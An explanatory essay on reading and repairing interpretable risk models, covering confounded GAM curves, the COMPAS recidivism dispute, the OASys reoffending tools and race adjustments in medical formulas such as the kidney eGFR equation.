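According to Lengerich and colleagues, treatment has brought the risk of patients with very high creatinine below that of patients with healthy levels. Dialysis saves lives, but it is hard to believe that it leaves people with failing kidneys at lower risk than people with healthy ones. Some of the patients with the highest levels may be on long-term dialysis and in hospital for something less dangerous. The model also has a curve for BUN, which rises with the same kidney problems, so the creatinine curve shows the difference creatinine makes among patients with the same BUN. Nobody has a strong medical intuition about what that curve should look like.

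Epidemiologists call this mistake the "Table 2 fallacy", which means reading all the weights in a regression as the same kind of effect. The name comes from medical papers, which often describe their patients in Table 1 and list the regression weights in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain it with a hypothetical study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. The regression also includes smoking and age, because both may affect the risks of infection and stroke.

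If their causal diagram is right, the weight on HIV is its total effect on stroke, but the weight on smoking is only a direct effect. Part of smoking's effect runs through HIV, and the smoking weight leaves that part out because the regression holds HIV fixed. The weight on age is also only a direct effect, since it leaves out the effects that run through smoking and HIV.

The problem gets worse if an unmeasured factor U affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV weight is still correct, because the regression already accounts for smoking and age, but the smoking weight now mixes the effect of smoking with that of U. The age weight is also wrong, although U has no connection to age. Among people who smoke the same amount, age and U become correlated, because someone who smokes heavily for their age is more likely to have U. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a short DAGitty tutorial, points out that a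 direct effect can have the opposite sign to the total effect.

This affects how to interpret the lung disease term, because the pneumonia model also includes blood oxygen, breathing rate and wheezing. If two patients have equally low oxygen, the one with chronic lung disease may have had low oxygen for years, while for the one without, it may be a sign that the pneumonia is severe. A negative term for lung disease would then be correct, even if lung disease makes pneumonia more deadly overall.

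The model also counts each patient's diseases. If the count includes chronic lung disease, a patient who has it gets both the negative lung disease term and whatever one more disease adds to the score. The lung disease term then reflects the difference between patients with and without lung disease who have the same number of diseases. Its minus sign may mean only that lung disease is less dangerous than the other diseases in the count.

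So a strange sign on one term is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault. Confounding by treatment can still make the whole prediction too low. To check whether it does, a reader has to add up every term that lung disease affects and compare the total with what doctors expect for such patients. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, describes the weights on adjustment variables as not worth reporting. This is sensible for a study of one cause, but a prediction model uses those weights to compute a patient's score, so someone has to look at them.

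### Equally accurate models that disagree

A curve's shape also depends on the algorithm that fitted it. Chang and colleagues compared several ways of fitting GAMs on ten datasets, including the pneumonia records. The four best single-input methods had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their curves could differ greatly.

Their most striking example uses records of defendants in Florida. One GAM shows no effect of race on reoffending, while another, slightly less accurate, shows a strong one. A third suggests that the length of a jail stay makes no difference, while the second shows risk rising strongly with it. People who each read only one of these models would come away with confident but quite different accounts of the same defendants.

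The first of these models, a variant of the EBM, always adds the next tree to whichever input reduces the error most. If race overlaps with another input that predicts the outcome better, the model tends to assign the whole shared effect to that input, and the race curve stays flat. The standard EBM adds trees to each input in turn, which spreads the shared effect over several curves and makes the race effect visible. A flat race curve therefore doesn't rule out a race-related pattern in the model.

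Chang and colleagues tested which fitting methods recover the true curves by taking real inputs and generating outcomes from five known models. They scored each method by its worst result, on a scale where 0 is the worst method and 100 the best. On the pneumonia inputs, the standard EBM scored 40.0 and the spline method 3.6. On the real pneumonia data, their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.853 and 0.852. An analyst who chose between them by AUC would in effect be choosing at random, and could end up with much worse curves.

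Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs such as the EBM, which Caruana, one of the paper's authors, helped develop. However, the EBM did worse than two other methods at recovering known curves, averaging 38.1 while they averaged above 50. Before editing a curve, it is safer to fit a second kind of GAM and see whether the odd feature is still there.

### Ways to repair a curve

Once a reader judges a pattern dangerous, the simplest repair is to set the model's term for that input to zero. This suits yes-or-no inputs such as asthma, but it would work poorly for age, where only one range is suspect and removing the whole term would also discard a lot of useful information.

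An editor can redraw part of the age curve. Wang and colleagues fixed the drop in risk after age 100 by raising the oldest patients' risk score to that of slightly younger ones. They checked the edit on 5,000 patients, 28 of whom were affected. It turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, lowering overall accuracy by 0.0004 (2 out of 5,000). They also noticed that the edit disproportionately affected women, who live longer.

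An editor can also force a curve to rise. The usual method, isotonic regression, finds the rising curve that is closest to the original, giving more weight to stretches with more patients. Suppose the score is 0.30 for 300 patients in their eighties, 0.40 for 150 in their nineties and 0.10 for 30 over 100. The last two are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their weighted average:

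(150 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.10) / 180 = 0.35

Forcing the curve to rise raises the score of the oldest patients, but it also lowers the score of people in their nineties, where nobody had suspected a fault. Redrawing the last stretch by hand would leave their score at 0.40. Forcing the curve to rise would also leave the jump at 86, because the curve already rises there. Wang and colleagues drew a straight line from 81 to 87 instead.

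The last option is to drop the input and retrain the model. This can be the worst repair for confounding by treatment, even though it looks the most thorough.

### What happens when asthma is dropped

In the invented hospital from the asthma case, 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and five of those 100 die under current care, compared with 108 of the other 900. Suppose that 80 of the asthmatics and 100 of the other patients wheeze, and that wheezing doesn't change anyone's risk once we know whether they have asthma. A logistic regression with both inputs gives asthma a weight of −0.95, as before, and wheezing a weight of zero.

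An analyst who distrusts the asthma weight deletes the asthma column and retrains the model, leaving wheezing as the only input. Of the 180 patients who wheeze, 16 die (8.9%), four of them asthmatics. Of the 820 who don't wheeze, 97 die (11.8%). The new model therefore gives wheezing a weight of −0.32.

| Group | Patients | Original model | Asthma weight set to zero | Asthma dropped, model retrained |
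|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, wheezing | 80 | 5% | 12% | 8.9% |
| Asthma, no wheezing | 20 | 5% | 12% | 11.8% |
| No asthma, wheezing | 100 | 12% | 12% | 8.9% |
| No asthma, no wheezing | 800 | 12% | 12% | 11.8% |

If the hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%, removing asthma from the model works, because it leaves nobody below that cutoff. If the cutoff is 10%, all 180 wheezing patients go home. With the same home death rates as before, 20% for asthmatics and 15% for everyone else, 31 of them die instead of 16. That is 15 extra deaths, the same number as if the hospital had followed the original model and sent home the 100 asthmatics.

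So the repair has saved nobody, and it has shifted some of the danger onto 100 wheezing patients without asthma, whose risk the original model had right. It has also made the fault harder to find. A doctor would probably object to a large negative weight on asthma, but the model no longer has an asthma term to notice, and a small negative weight on wheezing is easier to miss.

The better the other input identifies asthmatics, the more of the effect moves to it. If all asthmatics wheezed and nobody else did, the whole −0.95 would move to wheezing.

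Setting the weight to zero works in this example because the regression put the entire effect on asthma. An EBM spreads shared effects over correlated inputs, so some of the asthma effect may be in the wheezing curve, where it will remain after an editor deletes the asthma term. A simple check is whether the edited model's average prediction for asthmatics is as high as the editor intended.

Removing an input can also make a model less accurate for small groups. When Chang and colleagues removed race from an EBM that predicts income, its error rose by 0.15% overall but by 5.61% for a group of 311 Native Americans. Removing sex raised the error by 5.78% for women and 1.54% for men. In the Florida data, removing sex instead improved predictions for Native Americans, but there were only 11 of them, too few to conclude anything.

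### GAM Changer

Editing a curve used to require writing code. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a browser-based program, so that doctors and other experts could do it with a mouse. The user selects part of a curve and can then drag, flatten, straighten or delete it, or force it to rise or fall. The program immediately recalculates accuracy for all patients or for a chosen group, and lists other inputs on which the affected patients differ from the rest. It also keeps a history of edits that the user can annotate and reverse.

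Two physicians on the team used it. One edit set the asthma term in the pneumonia model to zero, which Wang and colleagues call conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. The other model was built from the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital and had an AUC of 0.865. It predicted whether a child was treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, not whether the child had sepsis, so a dip in one of its curves means that doctors treated fewer of the children in that range.

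The temperature curve had a dip between 103 and 104°F. The team thought doctors might have been waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down, so treatment came too late to be counted in the records. They flattened the dip and several smaller ones at higher temperatures. The physician worried about a child who died "because he didn't trigger the model by falling into one of those dips".

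Other edits depended more on values. In the sepsis model, predicted risk fell at very low blood pressure readings, where doctors would expect it to be higher. Only 19 of 5,000 children had readings that low, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician raised the predicted risk there anyway, because a false alarm about sepsis does less harm than a missed case. Wang and colleagues say that for prostate cancer screening they would lean toward avoiding false alarms.

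In the formal evaluation, seven data scientists each spent about an hour using GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. On seven-point scales, they gave the program an average of 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for being easy to understand and 7.00 for enjoyment. All of them had found counterintuitive patterns in their own models, and most already removed such patterns by other means, such as dropping inputs, so the program clearly meets a need. But the researchers had recruited them on the message board of the software library that GAM Changer works with, so high ratings were likely.

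The study didn't test whether people find real faults or repair them well. Participants got a list of suggested edits, such as raising the score of applicants with little debt, and there was no correct answer to compare their work with. Five of the seven thought the low score made sense, because people with little debt may have little experience of borrowing. Of those five, two raised the score anyway, one left it alone, and one wanted to ask a finance expert first.

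One participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected trend, because that seemed more objective. Another worried that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues accept that the feedback and the edit history can't stop someone from manipulating a model or adding a harmful bias.

They also did not measure what happens to patients. They note that small edits barely change overall accuracy, and that a repair could matter even if it changed the prediction for only one patient. They planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for use in a large hospital and follow its performance over time.

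## What has inspection shown about models that predict reoffending?

The researchers who found the asthma term could read the pneumonia model because they had built it. The best-known model for predicting reoffending belongs to a company that keeps its formula secret, so outsiders have had to study it by fitting readable models to its scores.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a questionnaire and set of risk scores that the American company Northpointe, now called equivant, sells to courts and prisons. Each score runs from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. COMPAS is a black box because the company keeps it secret, not because it is complicated. By the company's own account, it is a logistic regression on a few transformed inputs.

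### The dispute over error rates

Judges in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from the county sheriff, matched them to criminal records, and counted who was arrested for a new offence within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reports the results for 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white people.

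| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score.

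Northpointe disputed this, arguing that a score is fair if it is calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same rating are about equally likely to be arrested again. ProPublica's own figures of 63% and 59% roughly fit that standard. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), also rejects ProPublica's conclusion and attributes it to faulty statistics.

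Both sides were counting correctly. Let p be the share of a group who are arrested again, t the share of those people whom the score flags as medium or high risk, and v the share of flagged people who are arrested again. Then

false positive rate = t · p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v

The false positive rate is the share of people not arrested again whom the score had flagged. Across all defendants, COMPAS flagged 63% of those who were arrested again, and 61% of those it flagged were arrested again. If both percentages were the same for each race, the false positive rate would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because a larger share of Black defendants were arrested again. The actual gap was 21 percentage points, so about three quarters of it would remain in a score that met Northpointe's standard perfectly. Someone who obtained the secret formula would still have to choose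 between that standard and equal false positive rates.

ProPublica also fitted a readable model to the scores, a logistic regression that predicts whether COMPAS rated a defendant above low, using race, sex, age, prior offences, the current charge and whether the person was later arrested. Being Black adds 0.48 to the log odds, which ProPublica reports as a 45% higher chance of getting a higher score. That percentage applies only to men between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest. In this group, the model gives a white man an 18% chance of a score above low and a Black man a 26% chance. For someone who starts at 50%, the same weight raises the chance to 62%, which is a smaller proportional increase.

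### Comparing a copy with the outcomes

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fitted two transparent models to the Broward data. Both were GAMs built from short trees, like the EBM. The mimic model learned to reproduce each defendant's COMPAS score, and the outcome model used the same inputs to predict whether the defendant was arrested again. Because each model is a sum of curves, the researchers could subtract one model's curve from the other's for age and every other input. Where the mimic's curve is higher, COMPAS appears to treat people as riskier than their later records justify.

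The researchers first tried the method on scores whose workings they knew. One predicted whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon, giving 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave zero to the rest of the 40 inputs. Chicago police said that one of their risk scores used eight of the 16 inputs in the released data, and the mimic's curves were flat for the other eight.

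For COMPAS, the mimic and the outcome model gave closely similar results for the number of prior offences, and for age between 20 and 70. They differed on race. COMPAS rated Black defendants' risk higher and white defendants' risk lower than the outcomes warranted. It also rated women's risk too high and men's too low. At ages 18 and 19, the mimic showed low risk, but the outcome model showed the highest risk of any age.

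However, the mimic copied COMPAS scores poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on the 10-point scale, enough to move many people from low to medium. A random forest did no better, and adding 3,000 more people to the training data barely helped. Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked important inputs, so they compared the mimic's errors with those of the second model, which predicts outcomes. If a missing input affects both the score and the outcome, the two models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they studied.

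So each curve may include the effects of questionnaire answers that the researchers never saw. Tan and colleagues note that the race curve is also a problem because past discrimination may have affected the arrests used as outcomes. The result for women is more secure because ProPublica's raw counts support it. Of the women COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe offers a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

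### Reconstructing the age term

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object to fitting a copy at all when so many inputs are missing. If age is correlated with unseen answers, the copy's age curve will include their effect, as the effect attributed to wheezing included that of asthma in the invented hospital.

The researchers instead tried to isolate a single term. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, and scales for past violence, education and work, and failure to comply with supervision. Only the two ages can lower the score. A defendant whose first arrest is the current one, and who has the lowest value on every scale, should therefore have the lowest possible score for his or her age. If the researchers plot everyone's raw score (the number before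 conversion to the 1–10 scale) against age, the lower edge of the points should show what age contributes. The method needs at least one such defendant at most ages. The researchers could check whether there were defendants with the lowest values for criminal history, but not for the questions about work or drug use.

The lower edge bends, whereas it would be a straight line if the guide's formula were right. For the general score, the edge falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. For the violence score, it falls much faster among the young, by 0.205 a year until nearly 22. It drops by 0.78 between 18 and 22, about as much as over the following eleven years.

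This contradicts the mimic model, which had shown low risk at 18 and 19, possibly because the youngest defendants give low-risk answers to questions missing from the data, such as those on drug use. The effect of those answers would then appear as an effect of age in the mimic model but not in the lower edge. Nobody can check this without the formula. Both curves are easy to read, but at least one of them is wrong about how COMPAS treats defendants of these ages.

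The bend is the best-supported finding. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers a published reply from Northpointe's representatives, Jackson and Mendoza. They said the researchers had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a complete technical one, and that a guide for practitioners was not the place to discuss transformations of variables. Rudin and colleagues answered that the description was an equation. Northpointe comes close to conceding the point, since its defence implies that the software doesn't use the equation in the guide.

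### How much do race and criminal history matter?

Rudin and colleagues used the age curve to argue against ProPublica. In the 2018 preprint, they say ProPublica's regression was invalid because it assumed that the score depends linearly on age, but the regression ProPublica published sorts defendants into three age bands. The journal version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), says only that ProPublica assumed a specific form for age that appears to be wrong.

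That complaint is fair because the general score on the reconstructed curve falls by 0.82 between ages 25 and 45, which ProPublica treated as one band. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so part of the weight on race could be an effect of age.

To test whether race helps predict the general COMPAS score, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error of a linear model from 0.572 to 0.562, and three more flexible methods improved by similar amounts. They consider this difference small and hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

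The improvement is small, but average error is an insensitive way to detect an effect on a group. About half the defendants are Black. By a rough calculation, accounting for a constant difference of only 0.2 points between them and everyone else would improve the linear model by that much. On the reconstructed age curve, 0.2 points is about the difference between a 20-year-old and a 24-year-old. This isn't evidence that COMPAS uses race, which does not appear in the published equation. Answers about jobs and schooling could act as proxies for race and produce the same gap.

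The researchers' claim about criminal history has held up less well. After removing the age curve, they found only a weak relation between the general score and prior charges. They suggested that COMPAS might rely instead on questions about a defendant's circumstances, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. Jackson and Mendoza replied that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a clearer lower edge and accepted that cleaner data might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history. In the mimic model, too, the score rose with prior offences. Much of the relation's apparent weakness probably came from the researchers' data.

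Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that the agencies that use COMPAS have full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues reply that the person being scored does not. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS as advice at sentencing, provided the report warns them that the company, Northpointe, won't disclose how it weighs the factors. Rudin and colleagues add that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under patent, which they call a big change.

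### Wrong entries

A correct formula gives a wrong score if someone types in the wrong facts. Rudin and colleagues list 19 defendants whose violence scores look too low for their records. One had 40 prior charges and a score of 1, the lowest possible. A long record can only add to the score, so they argue that such cases should be impossible unless staff entered something incorrectly or left it out.

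Errors in matching records may explain at least some of these cases. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. At that rate, about 270 of its 7,214 defendants would have someone else's record attached or lack part of their own. A search for the lowest scores among people with the longest records would tend to pick out these people. The 19 cases show that something is wrong in the combined data, but they don't show whose data is wrong.

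The number of questions also matters, and it is disputed. The researchers wrote that COMPAS is based on 137 variables, and that a 1% error rate could put several mistakes on almost everyone's form. Equivant had already disputed that figure in 2018, stating in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later agreed that the violence score uses at most 26. If each item independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, three quarters of forms would contain at least one mistake among the 137 items, but only 23% would have one among the 26 used in the violence score.

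Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole in New York after an error on his COMPAS form. He found the error but could not get the decision changed, because he couldn't show that it had affected his score. With an open points score, he could have added up the points again. But an open formula does not prevent such errors. Rudin and colleagues also describe a Californian case in which someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a simple, open score. The court released the defendant, and he killed a bystander before his trial.

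### The CORELS rule list

Researchers have also built open models on the same Florida records. CORELS, an algorithm that Angelino and colleagues presented in 2017, searches for the best short rule list. It uses a branch-and-bound search, which discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none will beat the best one found so far. Its best-known product is the rule list described at the start, which predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who fits one of three descriptions:

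1. A man aged 19 or 20.
2. A person aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences.
3. A person of any age with more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. All three rules give the same prediction, so their order doesn't matter and a reader can judge each one separately. Jackson and Mendoza objected that a branch-and-bound search is neither simple nor interpretable. Rudin and colleagues replied that only the finished model needs to be simple, which is true for the purpose of reading the model.

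A reader can see at once that the model relies mainly on youth and prior offences. It uses sex only at ages 19 and 20, and it doesn't use race, work, schooling or the current charge. Yet Rudin and colleagues report that models this simple predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

The list's defects are just as visible. It flags a 19-year-old man with no record but not a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. It classes a 60-year-old with four offences from his twenties as a likely reoffender for the rest of his life. The age bands also differ between papers. Rudin's 2018 paper on black boxes gives them as 18 to 20 and 21 to 23, while the 2020 rejoinder gives the narrower bands above, so one version flags an 18-year-old man with no record but the other does not. Anyone can spot this difference by comparing the two short lists. Rudin and colleagues say they do not recommend using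 the list, and value it because people can criticise it.

### Arrests and youth as inputs

The objection to using prior offences as an input is that police records include only the offences police noticed. Suppose two 30-year-old men have each committed eight offences, but police make an arrest for one offence in four in the first man's neighbourhood and one in two in the second's. The first man will have about two arrests and the second about four, so only the second is flagged. If each commits two more offences in the next two years, the chance of at least one arrest is 44% for the first man and 75% for the second.

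The two men behave identically, but the rule list predicted an arrest only for the one who will probably be arrested, so it has done well by the usual measures. The difference in policing affects both the input and the target, so comparing predictions with arrest records cannot reveal it. Reading the list does show that its predictions depend on arrests, but judging how far arrests reflect crime requires knowing how the police work. Rudin and colleagues agree that convictions would be a better measure, and say they lacked complete data on them. Using convictions would remove some unfounded arrests but would still miss offences that the police never noticed.

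Youth raises a different problem. Nobody doubts that it predicts arrest, but courts often treat it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less responsible for what they do. Stevenson and Slobogin call youth a double-edged sword in the title of a 2018 paper on risk scores. Arguably only risk matters when a judge is deciding on release before trial, but both risk and blame matter at sentencing. A judge might take a year off a sentence because the defendant is 19, then add it back because of a high risk score that is due mainly to his age.

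A judge can see how the CORELS list uses age and decide what to do about it. COMPAS doesn't show the judge how much of a score comes from age, and the reconstruction of COMPAS suggests that age may account for a great deal of a teenager's violence score.

Using age to predict reoffending can also create a racial disparity. Rudin and colleagues tested a model with a single rule, which predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black than for white defendants, because the Black defendants tended to be younger. In the abstract, the researchers say this rule is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. That is an exaggeration, because the gap for COMPAS was about twice as large, and they accept in the text that COMPAS seems more unfair. But the example still supports their point that even when a rule is completely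 open and everyone can see the source of its disparity, people will disagree about whether it is fair.

A fixed age curve may also be wrong by now. Rudin and colleagues note in their rejoinder that the relation between age and crime has changed a lot in many parts of the United States. Users can find out whether the curve still holds only by checking scores against new outcomes. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), a study of misconduct in a New Mexico jail, calls for continual revalidation for similar reasons. It credits the jail's previous validation, in 2020, to Jackson and Mendoza, whose names are also on Northpointe's reply.

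### England and Wales

The prison and probation services of England and Wales assess people with the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which combines a long interview-based assessment with several scoring formulas. Outsiders can read some of these formulas in a Ministry of Justice spreadsheet linked in *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* (Statewatch, 2025). Statewatch, a campaign group, reports that staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025.

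The basic formula, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS 3), uses sex, number of previous sanctions, age at the current conviction, age at the first sanction, and type of offence to estimate the probability of proven reoffending within one and two years. These inputs are nearly the same as those in the CORELS list, so the same arguments about youth and policing apply. Two other formulas combine the OGRS 3 result with staff ratings of factors such as accommodation, drug misuse, attitudes and "temper control". These ratings are harder for an outsider to verify than a count of sanctions.

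Statewatch describes OASys as machine learning. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) call it a structured actuarial assessment rather than AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper commissioned by the official probation inspectorate. The label makes little difference to someone trying to read the formulas.

Checking outcomes revealed the most serious known faults. An official evaluation quoted by Statewatch found that the scores predicted reoffending less well for Asian, Black and Mixed groups than for white offenders, and that actual reoffending among all offenders together was "significantly below the predicted rate". Statewatch warns that higher scores may lead to harsher decisions on sentencing, bail and release. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite two 2024 publications which noted that the tools need revalidation as patterns of offending change. Nobody could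 have discovered either fault by reading the spreadsheet, because an outdated weight looks no different from a correct one.

Prisoners complained to Statewatch mostly about the entries in their records. Some said that staff had recorded the wrong offence or the wrong number of offences, or had attributed a co-defendant's actions to them. Several Black and other minority prisoners said that assessors had labelled them as gang members without evidence. They said such entries were very hard to get corrected. Rodríguez could identify the wrong entry on his form but could not tell how it affected his score. A prisoner in England can recalculate an OGRS 3 score from the published formula, but that is little help if the service won't correct the number of offences it uses.

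The government planned to replace OASys during 2026 with a system called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths. Like OASys, the new system will draw on actuarial reoffending data, according to McClory-Tiarks and colleagues. The ministry expects it to provide the infrastructure for more use of AI.

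## Do bias audits find more by reading the formula or by counting outcomes?

Checking outcomes exposed the worst known faults in the reoffending scores used in England and Wales, but reading the formula works better when the group treated differently is named in it. American medicine used many such formulas until recently, and any doctor could look them up.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) lists about a dozen medical formulas that adjust for race. One, for patients in hospital with heart failure, adds three points to the risk score of anyone who isn't Black, so a Black patient with the same test results looks less urgent. Another calculator gave Black and Hispanic women with a previous caesarean a lower chance of a successful vaginal birth, which could lead doctors to steer them toward another caesarean. The research network behind that calculator removed race from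 it in 2021 (*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*).

Vyas and colleagues found that developers often gave no reason for including race in a formula, or gave one that rested on outdated ideas about biology. They wanted doctors to question race terms rather than ban them all, by asking whether good evidence supports the term, whether a plausible mechanism explains it, and whether using it would widen or narrow inequalities. Reading the formula shows that it includes race, which is enough to raise these questions, but answering them requires other evidence.

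### How a race term changed a kidney result

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The estimate is called eGFR, and a lower number means worse kidneys. The equation that many American laboratories used from 2009, known as CKD-EPI, was

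eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Here S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. The exponent α matters only when creatinine is below κ, which doesn't happen when the kidneys are failing.

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the formula gives an eGFR of 141 × (3.6/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^55, or 17.9. If he is Black, the race factor raises the result to 20.8. American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. So if two men had the same age and creatinine, but only one was Black, only the other could start building up waiting time.

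The delay depends on how fast the kidneys are failing. With the race term, a Black patient's estimate falls to 20 only when the unadjusted estimate has fallen to 17.3. If the unadjusted estimate falls by three points a year, the patient qualifies about 11 months later.

The race term came from the studies behind the equations, in which Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, which was a conjecture. According to the Associated Press's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the adjustment dates from 1999 and relied partly on studies with few Black patients.

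Nobody had to search for the race adjustment in estimates of kidney function (GFR). Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive (2026) that before 2021, laboratory reports typically gave two GFR values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

### The 2021 equation

In 2021 the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new version of CKD-EPI that, as ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* explains, uses only creatinine, age and sex. For a man with high creatinine it is

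eGFR = 142 × (S/0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age

The same patient gets the following results:

| Equation | If he is Black | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

The researchers had refitted the equation instead of only deleting the race factor, so everyone now gets a figure between the two old ones. The Black patient now qualifies for waiting time. The other man still qualifies, but his kidneys look slightly healthier than before.

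Inker and colleagues (2021), who developed the new equation, checked it against directly measured GFR in 4,050 people. The old equation had overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 points for Black participants and 0.5 for everyone else. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 points for Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 for everyone else. The typical error for Black participants therefore changed direction but stayed about the same size, while the error for everyone else grew. Deleting the race factor from the old equation without changing anything else would have been less accurate, underestimating GFR by 7.1 points for Black participants.

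This is the main technical objection to the change, and it's fair. Whether it matters depends on how a doctor uses the number. An overestimate delays diagnosis and a place in the transplant queue. An underestimate can lead a doctor to cut the dose of a drug that the patient could safely take, or a hospital to turn down a healthy Black relative as a kidney donor. Inker and colleagues also reduced the conflict with race-free equations that use both creatinine and a second blood marker, cystatin C. These were more accurate than the new equations with either marker alone.

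### Giving back the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-inclusive eGFR calculations from 27 July 2022. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) reports that every kidney transplant programme then had a year from 5 January 2023 to search its waiting list for Black candidates whom the old calculation had delayed, and to request credit for their lost waiting time.

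Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the wait-time modification policy in March 2026. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received waiting-time credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years each and a total of about 51,000 years. The median credit is large relative to a typical wait of three to five years.

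When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, while other candidates saw no significant change. The rate among Black candidates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, but the rate for all other candidates fell at the same pace, so the gap that the policy had narrowed didn't widen again. The study compared rates before and after the policy began rather than assigning it at random, so something else that happened in early 2023 could have contributed. Still, the effect appeared only in the group the policy was meant to help, which is fairly good evidence that the policy worked.

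The factor of 1.159 was easy to read and remove, but reversing its effects took thousands of individual searches, which missed some people. Khazanchi told the Associated Press he was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit. Some may not have learned that they had kidney disease until their kidneys failed, and so would have had no earlier test to find. Some transplant centres also had more staff than others to search years of laboratory records from other hospitals.

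### Arguments for keeping race in a formula

Some researchers argue that a race term can help the group it names. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* studied a colorectal cancer risk score that uses family history. Records miss more of the family history of Black patients, so having no recorded relative with cancer is weaker evidence that they are at low risk. A score that ignored race underestimated their risk, and one that included it was better calibrated. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk when the score included race, compared with 66.1% when it did not. If doctors offer screening to people at high risk, removing the term would mean that some Black patients are not offered it.

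The race terms in the eGFR kidney equation and the cancer score look similar because both adjust for being Black. But the eGFR term delayed care, while the term in the cancer score would lead to earlier care. A reader who treated every race term as a fault would therefore be right about the eGFR equation but would wrongly reject the term in the cancer score.

*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* also defends what it calls a race-aware approach. Its example is a 2014 change to the kidney transplant queue, which began counting waiting time from a patient's first regular dialysis if that came before listing. Minority patients had often spent longer on dialysis before being listed. After the change, the gap between the rates at which Black and white patients joined the list narrowed, although the rates fell for all groups. But the new rule doesn't use race, so it is a better argument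 for thinking about race when designing a formula than for including race in one.

### Race terms in 2026

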